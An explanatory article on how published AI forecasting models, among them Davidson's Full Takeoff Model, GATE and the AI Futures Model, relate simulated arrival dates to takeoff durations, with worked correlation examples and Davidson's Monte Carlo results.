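# How AI arrival dates and takeoff speeds correlate in published forecasting models

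## What arrival date, takeoff duration and their joint distribution mean

Forecasting models of AI progress are computer simulations that project what AI systems can do over time, based on assumptions about computing power, algorithms, spending and research effort. Since 2023, several groups have published models that give both an arrival date and a takeoff duration. The arrival date is the simulated date on which AI reaches a chosen milestone, such as the ability to do all the cognitive work in the economy. The takeoff duration is the simulated time between two milestones, such as from AI that could do a fifth of that work to AI that could do all of it. Forecasters call a short duration a fast takeoff.

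The oldest of these models is the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson presented in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, wrote the code for it and later published its own model, *GATE* (2025), in which a simulated planner decides how much of the world's output to invest in AI. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released a scenario called AI 2027, with one model for arrival and another for takeoff. That December it replaced both with a single model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025).

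A planner worried that AI will arrive early, leaving little time to prepare, also needs to know whether early arrival tends to come with a short takeoff, which would leave little time to react. This requires the joint distribution, which gives the likelihood of each combination of arrival date and takeoff duration, because separate forecasts of the two don't show how they are related.

### One run, one pair

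Nobody knows the right inputs for these models: how much computation it takes to train AI that can do any cognitive task, how quickly research gets harder, how much companies will spend. So for each uncertain input the authors state a range and say how likely each part of the range is. A program draws one value for every input, runs the model forward with those values, notes the date of each milestone, and starts again with fresh draws. This is a Monte Carlo simulation. For the Full Takeoff Model the published analysis summarises 10,000 draws, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Each run that reaches the milestones yields one pair, say arrival in 2041 after a takeoff of 3.5 years, and a scatter plot with one dot per run displays the whole joint distribution. (*GATE*'s online tool instead computes one scenario at a time from settings the user picks, so there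 the pairs come from comparing scenarios.)

Once the inputs are drawn, they fully determine a run's arrival date and takeoff duration. The scatter across runs therefore comes from the modelers' uncertainty about the inputs, and any correlation depends on both the model and the input ranges. The date and duration can be correlated because one input affects both, or because the modelers drew correlated values for two inputs, as the AI Futures Project did for the inputs that govern how fast AI improves at coding and at choosing research directions.

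Suppose a model produces 100 runs, and someone sorts them by whether arrival is early or late and whether takeoff is fast or slow. The counts here are invented.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Late arrival | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The row and column totals are the marginal distributions, each of which describes one quantity and ignores the other. Very different joint distributions can have the same marginals. If every cell held 25 runs, the totals would still be 50 and 50, but the arrival date would carry no information about the duration. If the 40s and the 10s were swapped, the totals would again be the same, but early arrival would go with slow takeoff. With the totals fixed at 50, the early-and-fast cell can hold any number from 0 to 50, and that number determines the other three cells. A paper that shows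 only a histogram of arrival dates and a histogram of durations therefore doesn't show how the two are related.

A conditional distribution is one row or one column of the table, rescaled to add up to 100%. The planner wants the share of early runs that are fast, which is 40 of 50, or 80%, compared with 50% of all runs.

### The sign, and three ways to report the link

From here on, "positive correlation" refers to the correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration, so a positive correlation means that earlier arrival goes with faster takeoff. The literature uses these terms loosely. Davidson's tables, for example, have a column headed "takeoff speed" that lists years, so a larger entry means a slower takeoff. Correlating the arrival date with actual speed would give the opposite sign from the same runs.

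The usual correlation coefficient, Pearson's, is

r = cov(A, D) / (σ_A × σ_D)

where A is the arrival date, D is the duration, and σ_A and σ_D are their standard deviations. The covariance, cov(A, D), is the average over all runs of (A − mean A) × (D − mean D). It is positive when late runs tend to be slow runs. Dividing by the standard deviations confines r to the range from −1 to 1. For the invented table, with early and fast coded as 0 and late and slow as 1, r is 0.6.

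Pearson's r measures how closely the dots follow a straight line, and a few extreme runs can change it greatly. If five runs arrive in 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050 with takeoff durations of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years, later arrival always means slower takeoff, yet r is 0.93 rather than 1 because the dots lie on a curve. If the 2030 run has a duration of 40 years instead of 1, r drops to −0.43, although the other four runs are still in order.

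A rank correlation, most commonly Spearman's, replaces each value with its rank and correlates the ranks. It is 1 for the original five runs and 0 after the change, so it is less sensitive to such a change, though still affected by it. The choice of correlation matters here because simulated takeoff durations have long tails. In Davidson's simulations, the median is 2.9 years and the 99th percentile is 28 years.

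Conditional statements, such as "among runs that arrive by 2027, X% are fast", are easier to use than either correlation coefficient, and they can describe part of the distribution that an average over all runs would obscure. They also easily mislead when given without a baseline. For example, the AI Futures Project reports that in 35% of the runs that reach its superhuman-coder milestone in 2027, research progress after full automation accelerates more sharply than in the AI 2027 takeoff model at its median settings. Readers need the share among all runs, 17%, to interpret that figure. Both percentages concern how sharply progress accelerates, which is related to takeoff duration but is not the same quantity. A conditional figure for one year also cannot be converted into a correlation coefficient, because it does not describe the runs that arrive in other years, such as 2035 or 2060.

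### Runs that never arrive

Some draws are so unfavourable that the simulation ends before AI reaches the milestone. These runs have no arrival date or takeoff duration, so they are left out of the scatter plot. This loss of information is generally called censoring, though statisticians use that word only when the run stays in the data marked "later than 2100", and call it truncation when the run is dropped. Davidson's percentiles for takeoff duration are labelled as conditional on full automation by 2100, so they describe only the runs that reached full automation by then.

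The missing runs are unlikely to be a random sample. If AI is very hard to develop in a run, it will probably both arrive late and take off slowly, so most of the missing runs should be late and slow. If 20 of the 40 late-and-slow runs in the invented table don't finish by 2100, the table is left with 40, 10, 10 and 20 runs. Without any change to the model, the share of fast takeoffs rises from 50% to 62.5% and the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.47.

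A run may also reach the milestone that starts the takeoff but end before reaching the one that finishes it. Its takeoff duration is then known only to exceed some number of years. A median over finished runs leaves such runs out and is therefore too short. A statement such as "30% of runs finish takeoff within three years" can count them in the denominator as runs that did not finish in that time, provided the simulation continued for at least three years after takeoff began. Two published figures may disagree because they treat unfinished runs differently.

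### Effective compute, training requirement and effective FLOP gap

The models need a scale on which to measure progress, and they share one. Computing work comes in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of steps, so forecasters multiply the two:

effective compute = software efficiency × physical compute

If training methods become ten times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten effective FLOP at 2020 standards. *GATE* cites estimates that the raw computation needed for a given benchmark accuracy halves about every 9 to 16 months. Physical compute is the money spent on it times the FLOP each dollar buys, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of spending, FLOP per dollar and training efficiency.

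*GATE* acknowledges that representing all algorithmic progress as one multiplier is a strong simplification. A technique that achieves existing abilities with less compute and a new design that makes new abilities possible both count as "more effective compute", although they might affect the arrival date and takeoff duration quite differently.

The training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives a median estimate of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but considers the true value highly uncertain. Software progress reduces the physical compute needed without changing the effective compute requirement. Once algorithms are a thousand times as efficient as in 2020, 10³³ physical FLOP would meet a requirement of 10³⁶ effective FLOP.

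The effective FLOP gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20% of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude (10,000 times), and he finds anything from about one to about eight plausible. If the 100% milestone takes the median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, a gap of four orders of magnitude puts the 20% milestone at 10³² FLOP. The takeoff duration is roughly this gap divided by the growth rate of effective compute, so crossing four orders of magnitude at one per year takes four years. The arrival date depends on the larger gap between today's largest training run and the full requirement.

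*GATE* also has a parameter called the FLOP gap, but with a different starting point. It runs from the level of compute at which automation first rises above its present level to the level at which AI can do all tasks. Between the two, the automated share rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If the present share is close to zero, going from 20% to 100% covers four-fifths of the gap, so Davidson's gap of four corresponds to roughly five in *GATE*. The AI Futures Model also uses effective compute but sets the requirement by extrapolating measurements from METR, an organisation that tests how long a coding task AI systems can complete.

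### Ideas get harder to find

For software progress the models use variants of one equation, which descends from work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

S is software efficiency, the number of effective FLOP that one physical FLOP is worth, and dS/dt is the rate at which it rises. R is research effort, meaning whatever goes into finding better algorithms, such as people, money, experiments and AI labour. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. *GATE* writes the same law with spending as its input, R = θ × (investment)^λ, where θ is a scale factor and a λ below 1 means that doubling investment less than doubles progress.

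Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, S^(−β) × R. If β is above zero and effort is constant, this rate falls as S rises, and each doubling of S takes 2^β times as long as the one before. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, keeping the old growth rate takes 10 times the effort if β is 0.5 and 100 times if β is 1.

Effort may not stay constant, however, because better software makes better AI, which can do research. Suppose, for simplicity, that effort is proportional to S^m. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(m−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−m) times as long as the last. If m exceeds β, each doubling is shorter than the last, so progress accelerates even without more people or chips. If m is smaller than β, doublings still get longer, but by less than they would with constant effort. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is about whether m exceeds β.

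### Unautomated tasks hold back the whole

The models also need a rule for what happens when AI can do some tasks and people must still do the rest. *GATE* and the Full Takeoff Model treat work as a large set of tasks and combine them with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

output of all tasks = (average of x^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where x is the amount done of each task and ρ measures how well one task can stand in for another. *GATE* allows only negative values of ρ, which make the tasks complements: more of one is little use without more of the others.

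An extreme example has ρ at −1, one unit of every task at the start, and AI that supplies unlimited amounts of whatever it can do. If displaced workers stay idle, automating half of the tasks doubles the total, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. If the workers move to the remaining tasks, which is *GATE*'s default, these multiples are squared, to 4, 100 and 10,000. Either way, most of the gain comes with the last few per cent of tasks. Davidson's companion post has much smaller numbers for the early stages. He guesses that AI which automates 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed up that research by a factor of about 1.3, and that automating 40% would speed it up by about 1.8.

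The location of the bottleneck varies by model. In the Full Takeoff Model, it affects both AI research and the wider economy. In *GATE*, it affects the production of goods, while research depends on spending. In the AI Futures Model, a project that has automated all its coding can still run short of computing power for experiments.

### Each model starts and stops the clock elsewhere

| Model | Takeoff starts when | Takeoff ends when | Arrival date refers to |
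|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% of them | the end |
| *GATE* (2025) | The automated share of tasks first rises above its present level | AI can do all tasks | the end |
| AI 2027 forecasts (April 2025) | Superhuman coder | Artificial superintelligence | the start |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Automated Coder | Artificial superintelligence | the start |

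Davidson uses "readily" to mean that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they prioritised it. His definition of "automate" also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. *GATE* does not list takeoff duration among its outputs, so its row gives the interval that a reader can take from its curve of automated tasks.

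The AI Futures Project's milestones concern AI research. An Automated Coder can replace an AI project's entire coding staff. A superhuman coder meets a higher standard, because it can match on its own what the project's coders could do if there were 30 times as many of them, all as good as the best one and working 30 times as fast. Artificial superintelligence is better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

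A three-year takeoff therefore means different things in different rows. Davidson's measure ends when AI matches human professionals. The AI Futures measures continue past that point to superintelligence, a stretch that Davidson treats separately and expects to take less than a year. Even within Davidson's simulations, the median takeoff is 2.9 years when he counts tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years when he counts tasks in software and hardware research.

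The last column of the table matters for correlations because an arrival date that marks the end of takeoff equals the start date plus the duration, so a longer takeoff means a later arrival. With B for the start date and D for the duration, cov(B + D, D) = cov(B, D) + var(D), and var(D) is never negative. End dates and durations can therefore be positively correlated even if start dates and durations are unrelated. If each of the latter has a standard deviation of five years, the correlation between end date and duration is 0.71. Davidson's scatter plot has the end date on its horizontal axis, so this effect applies to it, though he also has substantive reasons to expect a link. In the AI Futures models, arrival marks the start of takeoff, so the var(D) term doesn't add to the correlation in their runs.

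## How a shared input sets the sign of the correlation: a worked example

Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). With that many inputs it is hard to see why a simulation gives the correlation it does. Four inputs are enough to show the mechanism. The four-input model below is this text's own illustration, and nobody has published it as a forecast. Its inputs are:

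- R, the distance from today's largest training run to full automation, in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. The letter stood for research effort in the equation for software progress, but here it is a distance.
- G, the last part of that distance, which AI developers cross during takeoff.
- s, the speed before takeoff, in OOMs a year.
- k, the factor by which automated research multiplies that speed during takeoff.

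Time is distance divided by speed, so the takeoff duration D and the years to arrival A are

D = G / (k × s)

A = (R − G) / s + G / (k × s)

Arrival here means full automation, the end of takeoff, as in the Full Takeoff Model.

The starting values are R = 8, G = 4, s = 0.5 and k = 2.5. The last three are rough figures from Davidson. He estimates that human investment alone would carry AI across the gap at about half an OOM a year, and that automation shortens the crossing by a factor of about 2.5. R = 8 is just a round number. With these values, AI developers need 8 years to reach the start of takeoff and 3.2 years to get through it, so arrival takes 11.2 years. (Davidson's full simulation includes further bottlenecks and gives about 5 years for takeoff at his best-guess inputs.)

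The example is cruder than any of the published models, in which speed changes gradually and AI already helps with research before takeoff. In the example, speed jumps from s to k × s when takeoff starts and then stays constant.

### Changing one input at a time

| Change | Years until takeoff starts | Takeoff duration (years) | Years to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| s from 0.5 to 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
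| k from 2.5 to 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| G from 4 to 2 | 12 | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| R from 8 to 10 | 12 | 3.2 | 15.2 |

Three of the four changes halve the takeoff duration, but they affect the arrival date differently. Doubling the speed s also halves the time until arrival. Doubling the automation factor k brings arrival forward by only 1.6 years, the time it saves during takeoff. Halving the gap G delays arrival by 2.4 years. The fourth change, a longer distance R, delays arrival by 4 years and does not change the takeoff duration.

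With R fixed, a smaller gap G delays arrival because AI starts to speed up research later. Each OOM takes 2 years before the gap and 0.8 years inside it, so moving one OOM out of the gap shortens takeoff by 0.8 years and postpones arrival by 1.2 years. Davidson finds the same tradeoff in his own model, where a wider gap makes takeoff slower and arrival earlier if the training requirement is fixed.

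Suppose a Monte Carlo simulation varies one of these inputs and holds the other three at their starting values. If only s varies, takeoff always takes two-sevenths of the time to arrival, so the dots lie on a rising straight line and the correlation is 1. If only k varies, A = 8 + D, and the correlation is again 1. If only G varies, A = 16 − 1.5 × D, and the correlation is −1. If only R varies, D is the same in every run, so the correlation is undefined.

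So the same two equations can produce a perfect positive correlation or a perfect negative one. An input pushes the correlation up if it moves date and duration in the same direction, and down if it moves them in opposite directions. An input that moves only one of them adds scatter along one axis, which pulls the correlation towards zero. In this example, k is such an input if arrival means the start of takeoff, but there is none if arrival means the end.

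### Adding up the contributions

In a real Monte Carlo simulation all the inputs vary together. For small changes, each input has a roughly constant effect on each output. Write aᵢ for the years by which arrival moves when input i rises by one unit, and dᵢ for the years by which the takeoff duration moves. If Δxᵢ is the amount by which a run's value of input i differs from its central value, then

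change in A ≈ sum over i of aᵢ × Δxᵢ

change in D ≈ sum over j of dⱼ × Δxⱼ

Multiplying these two sums together and averaging over all runs gives the covariance:

cov(A, D) ≈ sum over all pairs i, j of aᵢ × dⱼ × cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each term is the product of an effect on the date, an effect on the duration, and the covariance of the two inputs. If the inputs are independent, only the terms that pair an input with itself remain, and each of these is aᵢ × dᵢ × (standard deviation of input i)².

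This formula is standard in the science of measurement. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2011), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), gives it in matrix form and traces the correlation between a model's outputs to the inputs they share. In its simplest example, two quantities each have their own source of uncertainty and share a third. When all three sources have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the quantities is 0.5. Increasing only the shared source's standard deviation to 3 raises the correlation to 0.9, even though the equations are the same.

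For the four-input model, suppose the standard deviations of R, G, s and k are 2, 1.5, 0.15 and 0.5, which are also invented values. The effects are the derivatives of the two equations at the starting values.

| Input | Standard deviation | Effect on arrival (a) | Effect on takeoff (d) | Contribution to covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1/s = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 1.5 | 1/(ks) − 1/s = −1.2 | 1/(ks) = 0.8 | −2.16 |
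| s | 0.15 | −A/s = −22.4 | −D/s = −6.4 | 3.23 |
| k | 0.5 | −D/k = −1.28 | −D/k = −1.28 | 0.41 |

With independent inputs, the covariance is 1.48. The same approximation gives both variances. The variance of A is the sum of (a × standard deviation)² over the inputs, or 16 + 3.24 + 11.29 + 0.41 = 30.94. The variance of D is 0 + 1.44 + 0.92 + 0.41 = 2.77. The standard deviations are 5.56 and 1.66 years, so the correlation is 1.48 / (5.56 × 1.66), or about 0.16.

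That correlation is weak, even though several of the inputs have large effects. The contributions of s and G to the covariance are both large but mostly cancel. R contributes nothing to the covariance but accounts for more than half of the variance in arrival dates. The correlation would rise to 0.23 if R were known exactly, or to 0.60 if G were known exactly instead.

### The same equations with a different sign

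If the modeler knows s exactly but remains as uncertain as before about the other three inputs, the contribution of 3.23 disappears and the covariance falls to −1.75. The standard deviations of A and D fall to 4.43 and 1.36 years, and the correlation becomes −0.29. The correlation turns negative when the standard deviation of s drops below about 0.11 OOMs a year. Two forecasters who agree on both equations and every central value could still get opposite signs because one is more confident about the pace of progress before takeoff.

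The modeler can also let inputs vary together. Perhaps whatever makes full automation hard to reach also widens the gap between partial and full automation, so that large values of R tend to come with large values of G. A correlation of 0.5 between R and G gives them a covariance of 0.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.5. Because R delays arrival and G lengthens takeoff, the formula gains the term 2 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.4. The other cross term, which multiplies the effect of G on arrival by the effect of R on takeoff, is zero. The covariance between arrival date and takeoff length therefore rises from 1.48 to 3.88.

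The imposed correlation also makes arrival dates less spread out. A long distance delays arrival and a wide gap brings it forward, so they partly offset each other when both are large. The standard deviation of A falls from 5.56 to 4.87 years, while the standard deviation of D stays the same. Together these changes raise the correlation from 0.16 to about 0.48.

In this version, R affects the correlation even though it still has no effect on takeoff duration in the equations. Sorting the finished runs by R would show that the long-distance runs have slower takeoffs on average, but raising R alone in any one run would not change its takeoff duration. A scatter plot of R against takeoff duration therefore can't distinguish an effect in the equations from a correlation that the author put into the draws.

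The weak positive correlation here comes entirely from the var(D) term, which enters when arrival means the end of takeoff. If arrival instead means the start of takeoff, with independent inputs and the original standard deviations, the covariance is 1.48 − 2.77, or about −1.3, and the correlation is −0.14 rather than 0.16.

### How good is the linear approximation?

All of these correlations are calculated as if the effects were constant, but the effects vary. At s = 0.5, the effect of s on arrival is −22.4 years per unit. If that effect were constant, doubling s to 1 would bring arrival forward by 11.2 years, to today. The equations put arrival 5.6 years from now, because each further increase in speed saves less time.

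A small calculation shows how much this matters for the three main cases. Each input takes one of two values, one standard deviation above or below its central value. The original equations give an exact arrival date and takeoff duration for each of the 16 combinations. To give R and G the correlation of 0.5, combinations in which both are high or both are low get three times the weight of the others.

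| Inputs | Correlation, linear approximation | Correlation, two-value calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between R and G | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Independent, with s known exactly | −0.29 | −0.26 |

The approximation works well here, but the two-value calculation leaves out extreme draws. If s fell three standard deviations below its central value, to 0.05, takeoff would last 32 years and arrival would take 112 years. A few runs like that could raise Pearson's r substantially, but a simulation that stops in 2100 would exclude them.

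OIML has an example where the linear approximation fails. It computes a point's distance and direction from the origin, using two coordinates whose uncertainties have a correlation of 0.9. When the point lies very close to the origin compared with the uncertainty in its coordinates, the linear formula gives a correlation of 0.9 between distance and direction, but a Monte Carlo simulation with ten million draws gives −0.07. When the point lies ten standard deviations away, the two methods give 0.90 and 0.88. The guide therefore recommends checking the linear result against a Monte Carlo simulation whenever there is doubt. AI forecasts involve inputs that are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so the formula is better for explaining a published correlation than for estimating one.

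### Independent draws are an assumption too

A correlation of 0.5 between R and G is a choice by the modeler. Drawing them independently, though it looks more neutral, is also a choice, because it depends on which quantities the modeler decides to draw.

Suppose the modeler instead draws the stretch before takeoff, R − G, and the gap, G, independently, and R and G keep their standard deviations of 2 and 1.5. A wider gap now adds to the total distance, so R and G have a correlation of 0.75. The correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration is about 0.68, compared with 0.16 when R and G were independent, even though the modeler draws the inputs independently in both cases.

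The approaches differ in what they hold fixed when the gap between the starting point and the end point widens. If the end point is fixed, takeoff starts sooner and arrival comes earlier. If the starting point is fixed, the end point moves further away and arrival comes later. Fixing the end point makes more sense for someone with a good estimate of the compute needed for full automation, while fixing the starting point makes more sense for someone who can measure how much AI automates today.

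METR's model takes the second approach. Kwa assumes that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of AI research and development tasks by January 2026, and that going from 50% to 73% automation requires between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Because his model starts from the present level, a larger factor delays the date of 99% automation. In his sensitivity analysis, this factor and the rate at which software improvements get harder to find delay that date the most. Kwa leaves out the superhuman research taste that could drive takeoff, so he forecasts only arrival, and the note contains no correlation between arrival and takeoff.

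Kwa draws his inputs independently, but he points out that two exponents in his equation, one for the returns to labour and one for the returns to compute, are still dependent. This is because he draws their sum and labour's share of it, not each exponent separately.

Discarding impossible draws also creates correlation. G cannot exceed R unless takeoff has already begun. If R and G are independent and normally distributed, with the means and standard deviations used above, about 5% of draws break this rule. Discarding them leaves a correlation of about 0.11 between R and G in the remaining runs.

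Modelers impose other correlations deliberately. Davidson links the training requirement to the gap, which is similar to correlating R and G here. The AI Futures Project links coding and research taste, and the nearest equivalent in the four-input model is a correlation between s and k. Setting that correlation to 0.5, with everything else independent, raises the correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration from 0.16 to 0.27.

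A modeler can measure how much such choices matter by rerunning the simulation with the imposed correlations set to zero and the ranges unchanged. In the case with linked R and G, the correlation would fall from 0.48 to 0.16, so about two-thirds of it comes from the link between the inputs.

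## The Full Takeoff Model: how it works and what its simulations report

The Full Takeoff Model calculates the speed of progress from how much the world spends on AI, how research responds to that spending, and how much of the research AI already does. In the four-input example, the modeler entered that speed directly. Davidson built the model by extending Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, which assumed that algorithms and hardware improve at steady rates and produced only arrival dates. Davidson's model also tracks what AI can do on the way to full automation and lets that AI speed up further progress, so each run produces both an arrival date and a takeoff duration.

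### One time step

Each step of the simulation starts from the largest training run in the world at that date. The run's effective compute is the dollars spent on it, multiplied by FLOP per dollar and by software efficiency.

The program converts this number into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform by interpolating between the requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks. It also checks whether there is enough computing power to replace the workers, but this check changes the results by less than a year, according to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy version of the report.

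The rest of the step updates the three factors. Software and FLOP per dollar improve through research, which follows the law of diminishing returns that the later models also use. In Davidson's fit to historical data, each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, while each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. The third factor, the budget for the largest run, is the world's spending on AI chips multiplied by the share of those chips that one developer uses for a single run.

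Automation raises output in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. In all three, the program combines tasks with the elasticity formula, and Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5. If AI automates a share x of the tasks and the displaced workers move to the remaining ones, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). With unlimited AI labour, the factor is 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half of the tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three-quarters by between 4 and 64. These gains multiply those from human investment. If companies double the people and money in hardware research while automation doubles what they achieve, the effective research input quadruples.

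Some tasks in the model need equipment that neither people nor AI can replace, so even unlimited AI labour has a limited effect. Davidson's "wild guess" is that it would raise GDP about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold if the stock of equipment stayed the same. (The longer *Takeoff speeds report* gives about fourfold for GDP.) In software research, computing power for experiments plays the role of equipment. Higher GDP also increases training budgets. If economic growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster. The program then repeats the calculation with the new values.

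### Investment jumps at "wake-up"

Davidson assumed that companies and governments at some point "wake up" to the economic and strategic potential of AI, and that spending then grows faster. He did not model why they invest. The wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, according to the main text, or 3%, according to a footnote. Because the trigger is a share of tasks and not a date, the investment boom comes shortly before takeoff in every run, whether takeoff is in 2028 or 2060.

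Before wake-up, the labour and equipment in hardware research grow by about 4% a year, and afterwards by about 17%. For labour in software research the change is smaller, from about 20% to 25%. Ignoring automation for the moment, the components of effective compute then grow at these rates:

| Component | Growth per year after wake-up |
|---|---|
| Software | 31% |
| FLOP per dollar | about 23% at first |
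| World spending on AI chips | 22% |
| Share of chips in the largest run | 72%, until it reaches a cap |
| Sum | 148% |

These are continuous rates, so they can be added. Their sum of 148% multiplies effective compute by e^1.48, or about 4.4, in a year. That is 0.64 OOMs, though Davidson estimates about 0.7. (He also describes the share of chips as tripling each year, but a continuous rate of 72% is closer to a doubling.) Once the share reaches its cap, the other three components add up to 76%, or 0.33 OOMs a year. Davidson puts this later rate at about 0.4 because hardware progress speeds up over time.

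Hardware progress speeds up slowly because it depends on cumulative spending. When annual spending growth rises from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total still grows at about 5% at first, and its growth rate takes about eight years to exceed 10%. A simulated two-year takeoff therefore ends before the hardware boom has had much effect, apart from what automation adds.

Davidson calls his investment assumptions "hacky".

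### How automation shortens takeoff

At these speeds, human investment alone would take about eight years to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude. Extra delays and bottlenecks in the full simulation lengthen this to about 12 years, and automation then cuts it to about five, with takeoff ending in 2044.

The reduction by a factor of about 2.5 has a simple approximate explanation, which Davidson gives in a footnote. Let x be the part of the tasks that AI cannot yet do, so that progress means moving from x = 1 to x = 0. Without automation the speed is constant at 1, and covering the last fraction f takes a time of f. With automation the speed is 1/x, because people concentrate on the tasks that remain, and the same stretch takes

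∫₀^f x dx = f²/2

The ratio of the two times is 2/f. Takeoff covers the last 80% of tasks, so f is 0.8 and the ratio is 2.5, the same as in the simulations.

Because speed rises as x shrinks, most of the acceleration comes at the end. Davidson reports median doubling times from the Monte Carlo runs, in years, at different distances from full automation:

| Quantity | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
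|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Software efficiency doubles about every ten weeks in the last column. Davidson thinks world output grows too fast in the simulations, because the model has no delay between developing an AI and putting it to work. The takeoff durations below are also based on what AI could do, not on what organisations use it for.

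### The 10,000 runs

For most inputs, Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. The labels refer to takeoff, so an aggressive value makes takeoff faster even if it also delays arrival, as a narrow effective FLOP gap does. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each range the draws are log-uniform, so a value is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 if the range covers both.

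No draw can fall outside the range between the lowest and highest values. However, the instructions for the public code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, describe the three values as the 5%, 50% and 95% points of a distribution. That would put 10% of draws outside the range, so running this code might not reproduce the published tables exactly.

The training requirement is an exception. Davidson took its distribution from Bio Anchors and shifted it up by one order of magnitude, because full automation is a higher bar than the "transformative AI" that Cotra forecast. He also reduced the probability that AI needs more compute than evolution used, from 10% to 4%. He imposed correlations among some inputs, including the training requirement and the gap.

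Finally, the program rejects any draw that implies AI can already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research and development, then redraws every input except the training requirement. Wide gaps are most likely to be rejected, particularly when the training requirement is low, because they put the 20% milestone close to existing systems. This filter lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

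Davidson ran the simulation twice, with different distributions for the training requirement. The baseline distribution has a median of about 10³⁶ FLOP. He included the second, with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP, because some people considered his own estimate high.

| Percentile | Year of full automation, 10³⁶ | Year of full automation, 10³¹ | Takeoff in the economy, 10³⁶ (years) | Takeoff in the economy, 10³¹ (years) | Takeoff in R&D, 10³⁶ (years) | Takeoff in R&D, 10³¹ (years) |
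|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2025.7 | 2024.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 14.6 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 2100 or later | 2100 or later | 28 | 20 | 30.7 | 24.2 |

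Each column is a separate ranking, so a row does not describe a single run.

The baseline median of 2043 is ten years earlier than the Bio Anchors median. The median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, compared with five years at best-guess inputs, even though the draws are centred on those inputs. Davidson attributes about one year of the difference to the filter's effect on the gap, and another to runs in which AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In those runs, AI has already taken over much of AI research when takeoff begins.

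That head start shortens takeoff in the economy but not in research and development (R&D), where takeoff is measured from when AI can automate 20% of R&D tasks. This is why the durations in the last two columns are longer.

### Lower training requirements bring earlier arrival and faster takeoff

Lowering the median training requirement by five orders of magnitude makes the median arrival date 9.6 years earlier and shortens the median takeoff in the economy from 2.9 to 1.7 years. The share of takeoffs that last less than a year rises from about 15% to about 33%, based on interpolation between the percentiles.

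Epoch AI describes the second set of runs as the same analysis with a different distribution for the training requirement. The correlations Davidson imposed therefore still apply, so a run with a low requirement also tends to get a narrow gap and fast investment growth. Some of the 1.2-year reduction comes from these correlations.

In R&D the median duration falls only from 4.3 to 3.7 years, or by about 14%. The 20th percentile stays at 2.2 years, and the 1st and 10th percentiles rise slightly, so only the slower takeoffs get shorter. A possible reason is that if training AI takes little compute, developers have fewer chips for running copies of it when they reach each milestone, so AI adds less research labour. Davidson raises this problem for the period after full automation, if the training requirement is below 10²⁸ FLOP. The weaker response in R&D matters for comparisons with the AI Futures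 Project's models, because their milestones also concern AI research.

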